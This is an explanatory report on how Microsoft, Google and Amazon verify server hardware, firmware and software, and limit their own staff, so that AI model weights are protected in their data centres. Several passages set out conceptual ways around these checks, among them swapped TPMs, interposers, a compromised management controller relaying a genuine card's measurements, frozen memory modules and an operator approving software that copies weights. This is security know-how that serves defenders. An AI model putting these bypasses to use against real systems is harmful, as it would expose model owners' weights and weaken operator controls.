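A security chip can prove its identity, but Microsoft also needs to know which identities belong in its fleet. Microsoft described a system for this, Project Odyssey, in August 2023. Suppliers upload a signed list identifying the root-of-trust chips they have made, which goes into a provenance database. Staff can then check the chips' identities as factories build them into components, blades and racks. Microsoft makes further checks when the racks reach its data centre, and can check a chip's identity again when the server tries to join the fleet.

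Suppose a thief swaps a motherboard in transit for another of the same model with a genuine TPM bought on the open market. The TPM's manufacturer would vouch for it, and the firmware might be an approved version, but the provenance check would fail because the TPM's identity would not be on the supplier's list.

An attacker inside Microsoft might try to add the replacement chip to the database. To expose such changes, Microsoft checks the database against Azure confidential ledger, a record that users can add to but not alter. The ledger's software runs in a trusted execution environment, hardware that encrypts and isolates a program's memory so that the host system can't read it. Microsoft also provides a receipt for each transaction. The company says the ledger should expose tampering even by its own highly privileged operators.

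The ledger can show that nobody has changed a record since it was entered, but not that the supplier's list was correct in the first place. If a factory employee got a rogue chip onto the list before the supplier signed it, the ledger would permanently list that chip as legitimate. The check would also miss an interposer added to a board whose original security chips were still in place.

It is unclear how much of Azure uses the system, and Microsoft gives no figure. Microsoft's description also mixes what the project does with what it aims to do. For example, Microsoft writes that servers "are expected to" repeat the check periodically. James McFadden, a Lenovo executive, said Lenovo had put the system into both its component factories and its system integration factories.

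### Newer hardware inside the server

In 2025 Microsoft described two other components that affect which servers can join Azure. Azure Boost moves Azure's management software from the host's main processor to a separate controller, and lets only systems with an approved security configuration access Azure. Hydra, Microsoft's design for a baseboard management controller, has its own root of trust to authenticate and measure the controller's firmware. Researchers found the Supermicro flaws in this kind of firmware.

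Microsoft has also started to put a hardware security module, or HSM, in its servers. An HSM stores encryption keys and does the cryptography itself, so software can use a key without holding a copy. Cloud companies usually keep these devices in central clusters that servers reach over the network. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, a Hot Chips conference talk by Microsoft hardware architect Bryan Kelly (2025), describes central clusters as hard to scale and impractical for some workloads. The Azure Integrated HSM is a chip in the server that acts as a local cache for keys. According to Kelly's slides, Microsoft deployed it in all new Azure servers in 2025.

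Microsoft's *Enforcing trust and transparency*, a post from April 2026, repeats that the chip goes into every new Azure server and announces that Microsoft has published the chip's firmware and an independent audit report. Microsoft says it engineered the chip to meet Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware. That statement links to NIST's list of modules still in the validation process.

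Every new server has the chip, but Microsoft's *Azure Integrated Hardware Security Module overview* limits direct use to certain Windows virtual machines that run on AMD hardware and have at least eight virtual processor cores. Customers must also opt in. Keys in the chip are lost when the virtual machine reboots. The feature doesn't support Azure's confidential virtual machines, which the host's software can't access, although Microsoft says the chip supports a standard for binding it securely to such environments.

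The Integrated HSM protects keys, but it does not protect model weights while they are in use. If a model owner encrypts a checkpoint with a key held in the chip, someone who copies the server's memory won't find the key there, and so can't use it elsewhere to decrypt a stolen checkpoint. The weights are still readable in memory, because the training program must have the chip decrypt them before it can use them.

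### Differences from Google's design

Cerberus is an open specification, while Titan is proprietary, as Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Designing Open Source Data Center Security Chip* noted when Microsoft announced the project. At Google, Titan both checks the firmware and releases the server's credential. Microsoft divides these jobs between Cerberus and a TPM, whose firmware comes from an outside supplier that Microsoft trusts.

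Google seals a credential in advance to the software a server should boot, and Titan checks for a match locally on each start. Microsoft's service issues credentials after examining a host's boot evidence. This gives Microsoft's investigators the individual log entries, so they can begin with the measurement that failed. But a host needs a working verifier nearby when it attests, which may be why Microsoft puts one in each cluster.

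Withdrawing a vulnerable kernel looks simpler on Azure, since Microsoft can change the policy to reject any host that reports the old kernel at its next attestation. But a host that passed earlier already has credentials sealed to the old kernel's register values, and its TPM could keep unsealing them. Google revokes the old credentials to prevent this. Microsoft does not say how long its credentials last or how often a running host must attest again.

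### What customers can see

Microsoft describes the host check as an exchange between its own machines. The host sends its evidence to the Host Attestation Service and gets credentials back. Microsoft mentions no way for a customer to obtain the host's log, the policy or the result, though it may share more with particular customers under contract.

Customers have a separate service with a similar name, Microsoft Azure Attestation, but it checks the customer's own virtual machine. Microsoft's Trusted Launch feature gives a virtual machine Secure Boot and a virtual TPM, which is software that imitates the chip, to guard against malware in its start-up sequence. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK*, a study of confidential computing in public clouds, that the hypervisor takes part in managing virtual TPMs, which gives attackers more to attack. A virtual TPM's stored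 state is typically a file on the host, often encrypted but without built-in protection against tampering or replacement with an older version. A customer who used evidence from a virtual TPM to judge the host would be relying partly on the host's own software.

For confidential virtual machines, the processor signs the evidence. On AMD hardware, according to Eisoldt and colleagues, the report covers the processor's firmware versions and the virtual machine's initial memory and configuration. A customer can learn something about the physical machine from this report, but it isn't the boot log that the Host Attestation Service checks.

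The Integrated HSM post from April 2026 goes further and claims that customers and regulators can "cryptographically validate" that approved hardware, firmware and configurations are in place, but it doesn't explain how. Outsiders can inspect the published firmware and read the audit report, but neither proves that a particular server is running that code. To check that, a customer would need signed measurements from the server and a list of acceptable values, and Microsoft's customer overview of the chip mentions neither. If Microsoft did supply them for the HSM alone, the customer would learn which firmware protects the keys, but not which kernel or management tools can access the memory that holds the weights.

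## How network cards, accelerators and other devices are checked

A server's network cards, accelerators, storage drives and baseboard management controller each have their own processor and load their own firmware. The main processor's measured boot doesn't cover firmware that a card loads for itself, so a server can boot the software its operator intended while one of its cards runs unauthorized firmware. An attacker who controls an accelerator or a network card may be able to reach model weights without compromising the main processor.

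Google Cloud describes a related risk with bare-metal machines, which a customer rents whole, with no hypervisor underneath. An attacker could rent one, scan its peripherals for a vulnerable component, leave malicious code there and wait for the next customer. Google therefore power-cycles the machine between customers and confirms that measurements across the full system are as expected.

Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes the scheme behind such checks. A disaggregated machine has several roots of trust, each covering one part. One might measure what the main processor boots, and another what a network card in an expansion slot boots. A verifier elsewhere in the data centre collects signed measurements from all of them and compares them with a policy written for that machine. Google engineers who presented the system at the Open Source Firmware Conference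 wanted to recover from firmware vulnerabilities across a whole fleet and to reuse engineering work on many kinds of hardware.

### The policy for one machine

The policy is a signed file with one entry for each root of trust. The table shows an entry for a network card, with invented values.

| Field | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root certificate | The authority that must stand behind the device's signatures | The card maker's certificate authority |
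| Hardware identity | The one device that belongs here | Card 4417 |
| Firmware identity | The firmware that the root of trust itself should run | Version 9 |
| Expected measurements | A digest for each boot stage that the device reports | 52, then 18 |
| Name | A label for this root of trust | NIC_0 |
| Location | Its physical place in the machine | Expansion slot 3 |

The firmware identity is the identity of the root of trust's own firmware, and a verifier can read it from the device's DICE certificates. The expected measurements cover the code that the root of trust measures.

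Besides these entries, the policy has a single signature and a revocation serial number, which is unique to that version of the policy.

Google's control plane, the systems that manage its servers, builds the policy from two records. One is a hardware model, which lists the roots of trust that should be in the machine. Google creates it when staff assemble or repair the machine. The other lists the software that should be installed and which root of trust should measure each piece. The control plane combines the two, signs the result and writes it to the machine's storage. It generates a new policy whenever the intended hardware or software changes.

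A separate policy for every machine is practical for a company that already has an inventory of its machines, but would be much harder for an outsider. If a server has four devices and the operator accepts three firmware versions for each, there are 81 valid combinations. Jing, Steiner and colleagues (2025), in *Using Recursive Attestation to Scale Trust in Modern Heterogeneous Cloud Architectures*, argue that cloud customers have to track every valid combination, which makes checking fragile and error-prone. Checking each device separately would reduce the list to 12 values, but the customer would still need to know when the operator adds or withdraws a version.

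Jing and colleagues propose putting an agent in a trusted execution environment to check the platforms, so that customers need to attest only the agent and its policy. Their prototype runs on FractOS, a research operating system. Somebody would still have to update the agent's list of acceptable platforms, and customers would have to decide whether to accept that list.

### Why the policy sits on the machine it describes

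Google stores the policy on the machine to keep the job scheduler available. The scheduler assigns work to servers, and if it had to query a policy database before each assignment, a database outage would stop new work across the data centre. Instead, the verifier fetches the policy from the machine it is about to check. The public keys for checking policy signatures come with the verifier's operating system image, and Google regularly sends it a list of revoked policies.

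An intruder who controls the machine can tamper with the stored policy, but this gains them little:

- Editing the policy breaks its signature.
- Deleting it leaves the verifier with nothing to compare, so the machine can't pass.
- A policy copied from another server has a valid signature but lists that server's devices.
- An older policy for the same machine has a valid signature and may list the right devices. It might also permit firmware with a known flaw.

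The revocation serial number lets Google revoke the old policy when it issues a new one. A verifier with the current revocation list then rejects that policy. Google distributes the list through the same system it uses for other revoked credentials, with the same delay before every machine has it, but can push it out quickly in an emergency.

### One check from start to finish

Google checks machines at set points, including just before the scheduler gives a machine work. The check goes as follows:

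1. The verifier fetches the policy from the machine, checks its signature and looks for it on the revocation list.
2. The verifier sends a request for measurements to each root of trust, with a fresh nonce.
3. The baseboard management controller, or a similar component, passes each request to the right device over whatever connection the device has, such as PCIe or USB.
4. Each device signs its measurements together with the nonce.
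5. The controller collects the responses and sends them back.
6. The verifier checks that each signature leads back to the root certificate in the policy, that the hardware and firmware identities match, and that the nonce is the one it sent.
7. The verifier compares the measurements with the expected ones.

The management controller handles every message, but Google gives it no special trust, which is sensible given the flaws researchers have found in controller firmware. A compromised controller can drop a response, but then the machine fails the check. It can't change a measurement without invalidating the device's signature, and it can't reuse an old response because the nonce would be wrong.

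An attacker who controls the management controller might still be able to forward a request to a device somewhere else. Suppose the attacker moves the genuine network card to another computer and puts a malicious card in its slot. The controller could then send the verifier's request to the genuine card over the network. That card would sign accurate measurements of itself, and the check would pass, because the signature proves that the card answered but not that it is in the slot. Google doesn't discuss this attack in its account. The attack would require both physical access and control of the controller.

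If the machine passes, its jobs can get short-lived task credentials, which Google calls LOAS credentials. These are separate from the sealed machine credential, which identifies the server. A job needs task credentials for any meaningful action involving a networked service, and they carry the privileges the job requires. For a training job, those privileges might include reading a checkpoint from storage, in which case the weights would reach the server only after it had passed.

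If the machine fails, Google gives it no customer jobs, and automated repair systems try to reinstall its software. Google reports that bugs in software rollouts cause most failures, so it automatically stops a rollout when failures start to rise and alerts its engineers. On Azure, staff must investigate a failed host before repairing it. Google's approach returns servers to work sooner, but reinstalling the software could erase traces of an intruder before anyone looks for them.

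### SPDM

Google uses its own interfaces for much of this, but it also needs to check devices made by other companies. The common standard for doing so is the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). DMTF's *SPDM Specification* defines the messages one component can use to authenticate another and request its measurements. DMTF is an industry association that writes standards for managing computers, and engineers from Google, NVIDIA, Intel and AMD contributed to the specification. The specification first appeared in 2019 and reached version 1.4.0 in May 2025. It became an international standard with ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

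The component that sends requests is called the requester, and the device that responds is the responder. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the requests that its network devices support. The requester first agrees with the device on a protocol version and algorithms. It then fetches the device's certificates, challenges the device to prove that it holds the private key that matches them, and requests signed measurements.

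According to NVIDIA, its ConnectX-9 network card has a chain of six certificates. The first three come with the card's firmware image, and the factory adds a fourth. The card generates the last two each time it boots. One contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first firmware to run, and the other contains a hash of the main firmware. The card signs its measurements with the private key for the last certificate, so a verifier can trace each signature to a particular card and the firmware on it.

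SPDM leaves policy decisions to its users, so two companies could get identical reports from the same model of card and one might accept it while the other rejects it. NVIDIA has a service that supplies reference values for its ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3 devices, and it expects customers to write their own verifiers. A verifier can use these values to check whether a card's firmware is genuine, but only the operator knows which card should be in which server.

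A single component may need several roots of trust. The switch tray in NVIDIA's GB200 systems, which connects GPUs to one another, has separate roots of trust for the management controller, the processor's boot firmware, a programmable chip and the switch chips. A TPM covers the operating system's bootloaders and some firmware settings. NVIDIA exposes the TPM's measurements through a different interface from the management controller's, so a verifier that queried only the controller would miss the bootloaders.

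Nonce handling also varies. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*, which covers the BlueField card, requires the client to generate a new 32-byte nonce for each request. One of the switch tray's interfaces makes the nonce optional, and the management controller generates one if the client doesn't provide it. For protection against replay, the verifier needs to choose the nonce itself, because a compromised controller could otherwise return an old report along with the nonce used for it.

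### Caliptra

Google's defence against interposers includes Caliptra, which puts the root of trust inside a device's main chip. The specification, *Caliptra*, comes from CHIPS Alliance, a group that develops open hardware designs. It covers the main processors, GPUs, network cards and drives used in data centres. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project, according to CHIPS Alliance. The circuit design and firmware are open source, and the specification calls for chip makers to use them unmodified, so that a mistake found in one product can be fixed for all.

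Caliptra is among the first circuits to start when the chip powers on. In the basic arrangement, the chip performs a measured boot and gives each digest to Caliptra, which stores them and signs them on request. Caliptra can also sign for the software that answers SPDM requests, so a verifier doesn't need a separate protocol to reach Caliptra.

Caliptra derives its signing keys by the DICE method. In simplified form:

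S_1 = mix(S_0, H(Caliptra's first firmware), security state)
S_2 = mix(S_1, H(Caliptra's main firmware))

Here mix is a one-way function, and S_0 comes from a secret stored in the chip's fuses during manufacture. Each value yields a signing key, and each key certifies the next one. The first firmware passes on S_2 but not S_1. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the main firmware therefore gets only the key for that flawed version and can't certify a different one.

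The security state records whether the chip's debugging functions are enabled. On an accelerator, these functions could expose the weights in memory. A chip with debugging enabled derives a different S_1 and therefore a different key, and its certificate includes the changed state. An operator can reject the device on that basis, as Google Cloud does for machines whose debugging settings differ from the intended ones.

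Caliptra's firmware must have signatures from both the chip's vendor and the chip's owner, who in a data centre is normally the operator. If the chip's fuses contain a digest of the owner's key, Caliptra refuses firmware that this owner hasn't signed. Otherwise, Caliptra takes the owner's key from the firmware image and includes it in the attestation, and the verifier has to check that it is the right one.

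The specification excludes attacks that open the chip's package. It lists the risk that other parts of the chip send Caliptra false measurements but names no mitigation. In the basic arrangement, Caliptra depends on other code for its digests, much as an ordinary TPM does, although an attacker can't reach the connection from outside the chip. In a newer mode, Caliptra authenticates the chip's other firmware itself.

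### A swapped network card

Suppose the network card in a Google server breaks, and a technician replaces it with a spare. The spare is a genuine card of the same model with the correct firmware, but nobody updates the hardware model. At the next check, the verifier compares the new card with the old policy:

| Field | Policy | New card | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root certificate | The card maker's authority | The card maker's authority | Match |
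| Hardware identity | Card 4417 | Card 5203 | Mismatch |
| Firmware identity | Version 9 | Version 9 | Match |
| Expected measurements | 52, then 18 | 52, then 18 | Match |

The whole server fails because of the hardware identity, even though every signature is valid. Reinstalling the software won't help, since the identity belongs to the card's hardware. The location field doesn't affect the result because the card doesn't attest to its slot, but repair systems can use the field to find slot 3.

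An operator may have reason to reject a genuine card because the maker's certificate can't show who has handled it since it left the factory. CHIPS Alliance describes an attacker who copies a chip's factory secret before delivery and later uses it to impersonate the chip. To defend against this, a buyer can burn its own random numbers into a Caliptra chip's fuses when the chip arrives. These numbers become part of S_0 and give the chip a new identity, which the attacker can't compute and the buyer registers. The buyer's records would then include that card but not one that a technician bought elsewhere. Google does not say whether it uses this feature.

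In a legitimate repair, Google's systems first enter card 5203 in the server's hardware model. The control plane then generates and signs a new policy with that card's identity, writes it to the server and revokes the old one, so the server passes its next check. If someone later put card 4417 back along with a saved copy of the old policy, a verifier with the current revocation list would reject that policy.

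The check therefore depends on who can change the hardware model. A technician who swaps a card but cannot update the model will put the server out of service. One who can also register the new card could get a tampered card accepted, provided it still reports the right firmware. Google writes that its control plane keeps the hardware model current when staff swap parts, but it doesn't explain how it confirms a new card's identity or whether a second person has to approve it.

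### What a network card's attestation leaves out

NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists everything that a ConnectX-9 card reports, including hashes of its firmware and configuration, version numbers, device identifiers and the status of its debug tokens. These tokens unlock special functions for support and debugging. For each kind of token, one bit shows whether it is in use and another shows whether anyone has applied it since the last reset. NVIDIA's reference values have all these bits clear, so a verifier would detect a token that someone had used and then removed, unless they had reset the card afterwards.

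Neither this list nor the one for the previous generation, ConnectX-8, has an entry for whether the card encrypts the traffic passing through it or who holds the keys. One of the configuration hashes might cover a setting related to encryption, but NVIDIA doesn't mention any, and a configuration hash wouldn't identify keys that software loads later. Two cards with the same firmware and configuration could report the same measurements while one sent model weights encrypted and the other sent them unencrypted.

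SPDM can set up encrypted sessions, but these protect messages between the requester and the device, not the traffic the card sends to other servers. None of the requests NVIDIA lists for its network devices opens such a session.

Google encrypts much of its traffic. According to Google Cloud, its network cards use an encryption standard called PSP, and customer data is encrypted when it crosses the switches between servers. Some of its machine learning systems instead use "proprietary transport security mechanisms", which Google Cloud does not describe. A model owner can't confirm any of this from the card's attestation. If the traffic is encrypted, someone who taps a cable would see only ciphertext, but an operator whose software manages the keys could still decrypt any traffic it recorded.

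## How operators restrict their own staff

The large cloud companies build their fleet integrity programs partly to guard against their own employees. A technician who repairs servers can reach the memory modules, and an engineer who maintains the cluster software could add code that copies a customer's data. An outsider who steals either person's credentials gets some of the same access. Google polices the access its staff need, while Amazon built servers that staff can't log in to.

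### The insiders Google plans for

Google Cloud lists threats from insiders in its September 2024 account of Titanium, the hardware architecture that includes Titan. Some insiders have physical access to the machines, and others have logical access because they develop, debug and support the software. The list also includes insiders who misuse the control plane, for example to send harmful firmware to many machines at once.

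| Kind of insider | Attack | Measure Google names |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Steal a drive and read it elsewhere | Encrypt stored data, and never keep the keys permanently on the machine that holds the drive |
| Physical access | Tap a network cable | Encrypt traffic in dedicated hardware |
| Physical access | Freeze a memory module, remove it and read it elsewhere | Encrypt memory on machines that use confidential computing |
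| Physical access | Plug a malicious device into the server | Leave the connectors off the board, and limit which memory an attached device can reach |
| Logical access | Use staff credentials to get into virtual machines or their hosts | Keep administrators out of customer environments, so that data is reachable only through defined interfaces |
| Control plane | Send out old firmware with a known flaw | Titan rejects it, and the control plane gives the machine no work |
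| Control plane | Turn on a chip's debugging functions | Caliptra measures the debug settings, and machines in the wrong state get no work |
| Control plane | Take over a backend service to reach customers | Let nobody use the credential systems alone |

Encrypting stored data matters for model weights because a stolen drive could hold a checkpoint. Google Cloud writes that its key management service can require a storage server to have the right hardware identity and firmware before giving it the keys to its data. This is a form of key release, in which a service hands over a decryption key only after checking attestation evidence. A thief who connected the drive to their own computer would not get the key.

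An attack using a frozen memory module is harder to defend against. Memory chips lose their contents gradually when the power goes off, and more slowly when cold, so a thief might have time to move them to another computer. Google encrypts memory as part of confidential computing, which not every workload uses. Google Cloud also encrypts memory on other machines in its "lower assurance edge data centers", but it mentions no equivalent for ordinary machines in its main data centres. There, the protection seems to be the building's physical security.

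Google Cloud relies on defined interfaces to restrict staff with logical access. An administrator who can reach data only through these interfaces can do only what they allow, unless the administrator can change the software behind them.

### What a program must satisfy before it runs

Google runs most of its software as jobs on Borg, a system that decides which machine runs which program. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes a check that Borg makes before it starts a job. In the default process, a program reaches a server as follows:

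1. An engineer writes a change, and at least one other engineer reviews and approves it.
2. A build system that the engineers can't interfere with compiles the code. It signs a record of the source files, the build settings and the hashes of the results.
3. Someone submits a job to Borg, with a configuration that names the program and its settings.
4. Borg's central controller asks Binary Authorization whether the job meets the policy of the service it will run as.
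5. If it does, the controller gives the job a certificate for that service's identity, which the job needs to reach other services and their data.

Each service has its own policy, and changing the policy also requires a review. The default policy has three requirements. Google must be able to trace the program back to readable source code, which it keeps for at least 18 months. The code must come from an approved place in Google's repository, which generally means that somebody has reviewed it. The configuration must go through the same review as the code. Otherwise, an engineer could change where a training program writes its checkpoints without changing the reviewed code.

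On a Google server, measured boot covers the software that starts with the machine, and Binary Authorization covers the jobs that arrive afterwards. If Google had only Binary Authorization, an intruder who replaced the kernel could read the memory of a job that had passed every review. If it had only measured boot, an approved kernel would run any program an engineer submitted. Binary Authorization uses Google's own software to check jobs against Google's own records, so customers receive no signed evidence of which jobs ran.

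In an emergency, a Google developer can override the check by setting a flag and giving a justification. Binary Authorization then logs the job, keeps a reference to the code and notifies the central security team and the service's owners. Google also checks running jobs at least once a day and reports those that no longer meet their policy. These steps alert Google only after the unreviewed code has started, which may be too late if the code was copying weights.

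Google also makes an exception for machine learning code. It writes that human review before deployment doesn't suit the iterative development of such code, and that it has "alternative controls" for this work, which it doesn't describe. Machine learning code works directly on the weights, so a model owner would want to know how Google controls changes to it.

### Requiring a second person

Google describes its limits on administrators in an account updated in June 2026. The company wants every change to its production systems to be made by automation, checked first by software, or made through an emergency procedure that leaves an audit trail. It calls the controls that remove people from the process No Persons, or NoPe. The most important of these is multi-party authorization, which requires a second authorized employee to approve a request. For sensitive services, the request must also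 cite an ongoing production emergency.

The most direct way for an engineer on a training service's team to steal model weights would be to open a shell on the server, a session in which a person can type any command. Google has removed shell access to production machines for most staff. Engineers can instead send commands through a safe proxy, a tool that runs only the commands its rules permit. The proxy might report a job's memory use without approval, but a second person would have to approve a command to read the job's data.

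The engineer could instead ask to join the production role that owns the data. Google has replaced permanent membership with temporary grants, usually for less than a day, which require a justification and an approver. If the engineer tries to put the copying code into the training program, Binary Authorization applies, perhaps in the looser form used for machine learning. Each attempt leaves a record and either fails or involves a colleague.

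A colleague can still approve a request without reading it properly. Google partly addresses this by auditing access afterwards. For its most security-critical services, such as those that manage identities, a security team checks every grant. Google also turns off core dumps for these services. A core dump is a copy of a program's memory saved to disk when the program crashes, and on a training server it could contain weights. Google doesn't say whether its training jobs have the same protections.

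According to the same account, most production services use the highest levels of these controls. Others have exceptions with a business justification, which Google records in a risk register. A few teams that work on low-level infrastructure keep shell access for difficult faults, but need approval each time they use it. Google lets one person open a shell alone only when its staff would otherwise be locked out of their own systems. It stores the keys for this offline on tamper-resistant hardware and logs a transcript of the whole session. Google bans shell access for Private AI Compute, one of its AI inference services.

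The same concern applies to the keys that sign software and authorise access, since someone who stole one could bypass the approvals. Google therefore arranges the keys of most services in a hierarchy. A root key certifies the keys below it, and services use only these lower keys from day to day. If a lower key leaks, Google can replace it without changing the root key. According to Google Cloud, the company keeps some root keys in safes and hardware security modules with no network connection, and the others in the memory of a group of production data stores that use Paxos, a protocol that lets several computers agree on shared data even if some of them fail.

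Keeping a root key offline helps protect it from a thief on the network, but its security still depends on the procedure for taking it out of the safe. Google decides who may take part in that procedure.

### Amazon's servers without a login

Google still has to control staff access through shells and proxies. Amazon Web Services (AWS) took a different approach with the Nitro System, launched in 2017. AWS says that no person or system, including staff with the highest privileges, can log in to a Nitro host, read the memory of a customer's virtual machine on it, or read customer data on its encrypted storage.

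On a conventional host, the network, storage and management software runs on the same processor as the customers' virtual machines, so an administrator who logs in to the host may be able to reach all of them. Amazon moved this software onto separate cards, each with its own processor. The main processor runs the customers' virtual machines on a small hypervisor, which has no shell or interactive debugging interface (Wilson 2026, *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*). The hypervisor waits for commands from a controller on one of the cards, sent over a private connection inside the server. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, the hypervisor and the other components never start a connection to the outside while in production, but listen for a defined set of commands and return the results.

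Staff maintain hosts through an administrative interface that offers a limited list of operations, none of which returns customer data. The interface identifies the caller, checks their permission and logs the request. The hosts have no shell that an employee could use to read a workload's memory, even with a colleague's approval.

Amazon's design makes debugging harder because its engineers can't examine a faulty host in place. AWS writes that in rare cases it has to work with the customer to reproduce a problem on separate debugging hardware. The design also has no emergency bypass like the one Google keeps for lockouts. Amazon can do without one partly because it treats a host it can't repair remotely much like one with a hardware fault, which a large cloud has to handle anyway.

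Amazon can change the list of operations. Someone has to write, approve and sign each new version of the hypervisor and the software on the cards, so the restriction depends heavily on Amazon's controls over its own development process.

### What NCC Group examined

Amazon hired the security consultancy NCC Group to review its claims in late 2022. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, the German edition of the report, assess seven of them:

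- Employees have no way to log in to the host.
- The administrative interfaces can't reach customer content on the host.
- Employees can't read customer content on the host's own storage or on encrypted network volumes.
- Employees can't read encrypted data as it crosses the network.
- Every use of the administrative interfaces requires authentication and authorisation.
- Amazon logs every such use.
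- Hosts run only tested, signed software from an authorised distribution service, and employees can't install code directly.

Redford and Kuan conclude that the design fully supports all seven claims. The claim about storage doesn't cover unencrypted network volumes, which customers can still use. Redford and Kuan also explain how the design limits an administrator who abuses their access. Each administrator works with a token that names the machines it covers and soon expires, and quotas limit how many machines one person can affect. In their view, a malicious administrator could do about as much damage as a minor hardware failure.

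The conclusion concerns the design. The reviewers interviewed senior Nitro engineers, including the lead developer, and read Amazon's internal documents, one of them partly blacked out, through an Amazon system without making copies. They did no hands-on testing and didn't examine the implementation in detail. They also excluded the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro Cards, physical security and the wider control plane of EC2, Amazon's virtual machine service.

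A review of this kind can find a flaw such as an administrative command that returns a virtual machine's memory, but not a hypervisor bug with the same effect or a feature that the documents leave out. Redford and Kuan state that they can't vouch that what Amazon told them is accurate or that the system matches its design.

### Assurance since 2023

In 2025, NCC Group reviewed another Amazon service, a managed version of Kubernetes, which is software for running programs across many machines. *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service Platform Architecture Security Review* (Natesan and Leadbeater, 2025) confirmed eight claims about the management servers that Amazon runs for its customers, again based on interviews and documents. One claim is that staff can run only approved commands on these servers and that none of the commands reach customer content. The reviewers didn't read the list of approved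 commands or the code that enforces it. Another claim is that several people must approve any change to the administrative interfaces, so this service relies on a multi-party rule as well as a restricted interface.

Amazon has also begun to prove properties of the code itself. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small part of the hypervisor that controls all access to virtual machines' memory, processor state and devices, including access by the rest of the hypervisor. Amazon uses formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of the program behaves as specified for every possible input. The proofs cover the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and show that unauthorised parties cannot access a virtual machine's private data. Wilson says the proofs are 330,000 lines long and are checked by a program called Isabelle/HOL.

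The proofs cover part of what NCC Group left out. A proof about the code can rule out bugs that a design review misses, but only in the operations it covers. It also depends on the hardware and the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, working correctly. The engine became generally available in 2026 on instances with Graviton5, one of Amazon's own processors. Amazon says it will extend the proofs and plans to let third parties inspect them and the code. Until third parties can do so, outsiders have to rely on Amazon's account of the result.

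Wilson's slides list four items under "Independent Validation of Our Claims", but only one, a review by NCC Group, came from outside Amazon. The others are two Amazon white papers and the company's service terms, which include the restrictions on operator access. The service terms make the restrictions a contractual promise, so a customer could sue if it found out that Amazon had broken them.

If these controls work as described and the organisation follows its own rules, no single employee can read a workload's memory through a login, an administrative interface or newly deployed code. At Google, this does not cover the lockout procedure or any service that has an exception.

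## Why a server that passes can still expose weights to its operator

Staff controls can stop an employee who breaks the operator's rules, but they are much weaker if the operator itself decides to copy the weights. Fleet checks have the same limit. The argument has four steps:

1. A server passes a fleet check when its measurements and identity match the reference values.
2. In a fleet integrity program, the operator chooses the reference values, signs the policy, runs the verifier and issues the credentials.
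3. Approved software on the host can read a workload's memory unless the hardware prevents it.
4. The operator can therefore approve software that copies weights. Servers running it will pass every check, and no outside party will have a trace to inspect.

This is an argument about what an operator could do. It doesn't imply that Google, Microsoft or Amazon copies its customers' models.

### A match with the reference values

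The toy hash from the first section (old value times 7, plus the new digest, last two digits only) shows what happens when the operator changes approved software. The intended boot had a kernel with digest 85 and ended with 02 in the register. Suppose the operator's engineers add a memory-copying function to that kernel, which changes its digest to 86 and the final register value to 03. If the list of reference values still has 02, the server fails. If the operator replaces 02 with 03, as it would for an ordinary security patch, the server passes and gets its credentials.

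Boot checks catch any change, however small. This makes them effective against people who can alter a server but not the list it is checked against, such as a supplier or a previous customer, but the operator can alter both. Google similarly writes, about its own build system, that attestation of software is only as good as the infrastructure that builds it.

Publishing the measurements wouldn't be enough to show customers whether a kernel copies memory. A customer who saw a measurement change from 02 to 03 would know that the kernel had changed, but kernels change with every patch. To find out whether the new one copies memory, the customer would need its source code and a way to confirm that the operator had compiled the running kernel from it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, recommends reproducible builds for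 programs that handle weights inside a trusted execution environment. Each party compiles the same source code and checks the result against the published program. If the others can't repeat one party's build, they can't be sure what that party added. The same reasoning applies to a host kernel.

Boot measurements date from the last boot, so they also reveal little about a later compromise. If an intruder exploits a flaw in the running kernel, the TPM's registers keep their old values, however often the verifier reads them. Microsoft expects its service to flag tampering at a host's next attestation, but an attack that exists only in memory may never enter the boot log. A reboot removes the attack, and the new measurements show nothing wrong.

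Such an intruder may need little time. If a model's 2 terabytes of weights are spread evenly over 100 servers, each server holds 20 gigabytes, which takes 20 seconds to copy at one gigabyte per second. A training job can run for months after the check that admitted it. Azure's code integrity policy blocks unapproved drivers during that time, but an exploit inside the approved kernel may not need to load a driver.

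The operator can also exploit this gap. If an approved maintenance tool can read memory, the operator can run it after boot without modifying the kernel.

### Approval by several people

One objection to the second step is that no single person at the operator controls the reference values. Google Cloud writes that multi-party controls prevent any single employee account, even one taken over by an intruder, from carrying out the attacks it lists. Its staff also can't log in to the control plane to retrieve keys.

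Requiring two approvers is a good defence against a rogue administrator. If one engineer in a thousand would copy weights for an outside buyer, and the company picks the two approvers independently, only one pair in a million will be two such people. The calculation fails when both approvers have the same reason to say yes, such as an instruction from management presented as a security patch or a legal requirement.

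*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reproduces NIST's suggestion to rotate the people who approve sensitive actions to reduce the risk of collusion. Rotation makes it harder for two colleagues to develop an arrangement over time, but both still work for the operator.

Multi-party approval does make it harder for management to hide a decision to copy the weights. Someone has to write the copying code, someone else has to review it, and others may notice the traffic. Any of them could refuse or tell a journalist. The source code and the approvals would also stay in the operator's records, where an internal investigator or a court might find them. But a model owner can't inspect those records, and it can't tell whether reviewers refused such a request or never received one.

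### How host software reads memory

On an ordinary server, the operating system kernel or the hypervisor controls which programs can use which parts of memory, so it can read all the memory. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of how companies run language models on rented infrastructure, lists administrators with root privileges among the threats to model weights because their full control of the operating system lets them inspect raw memory.

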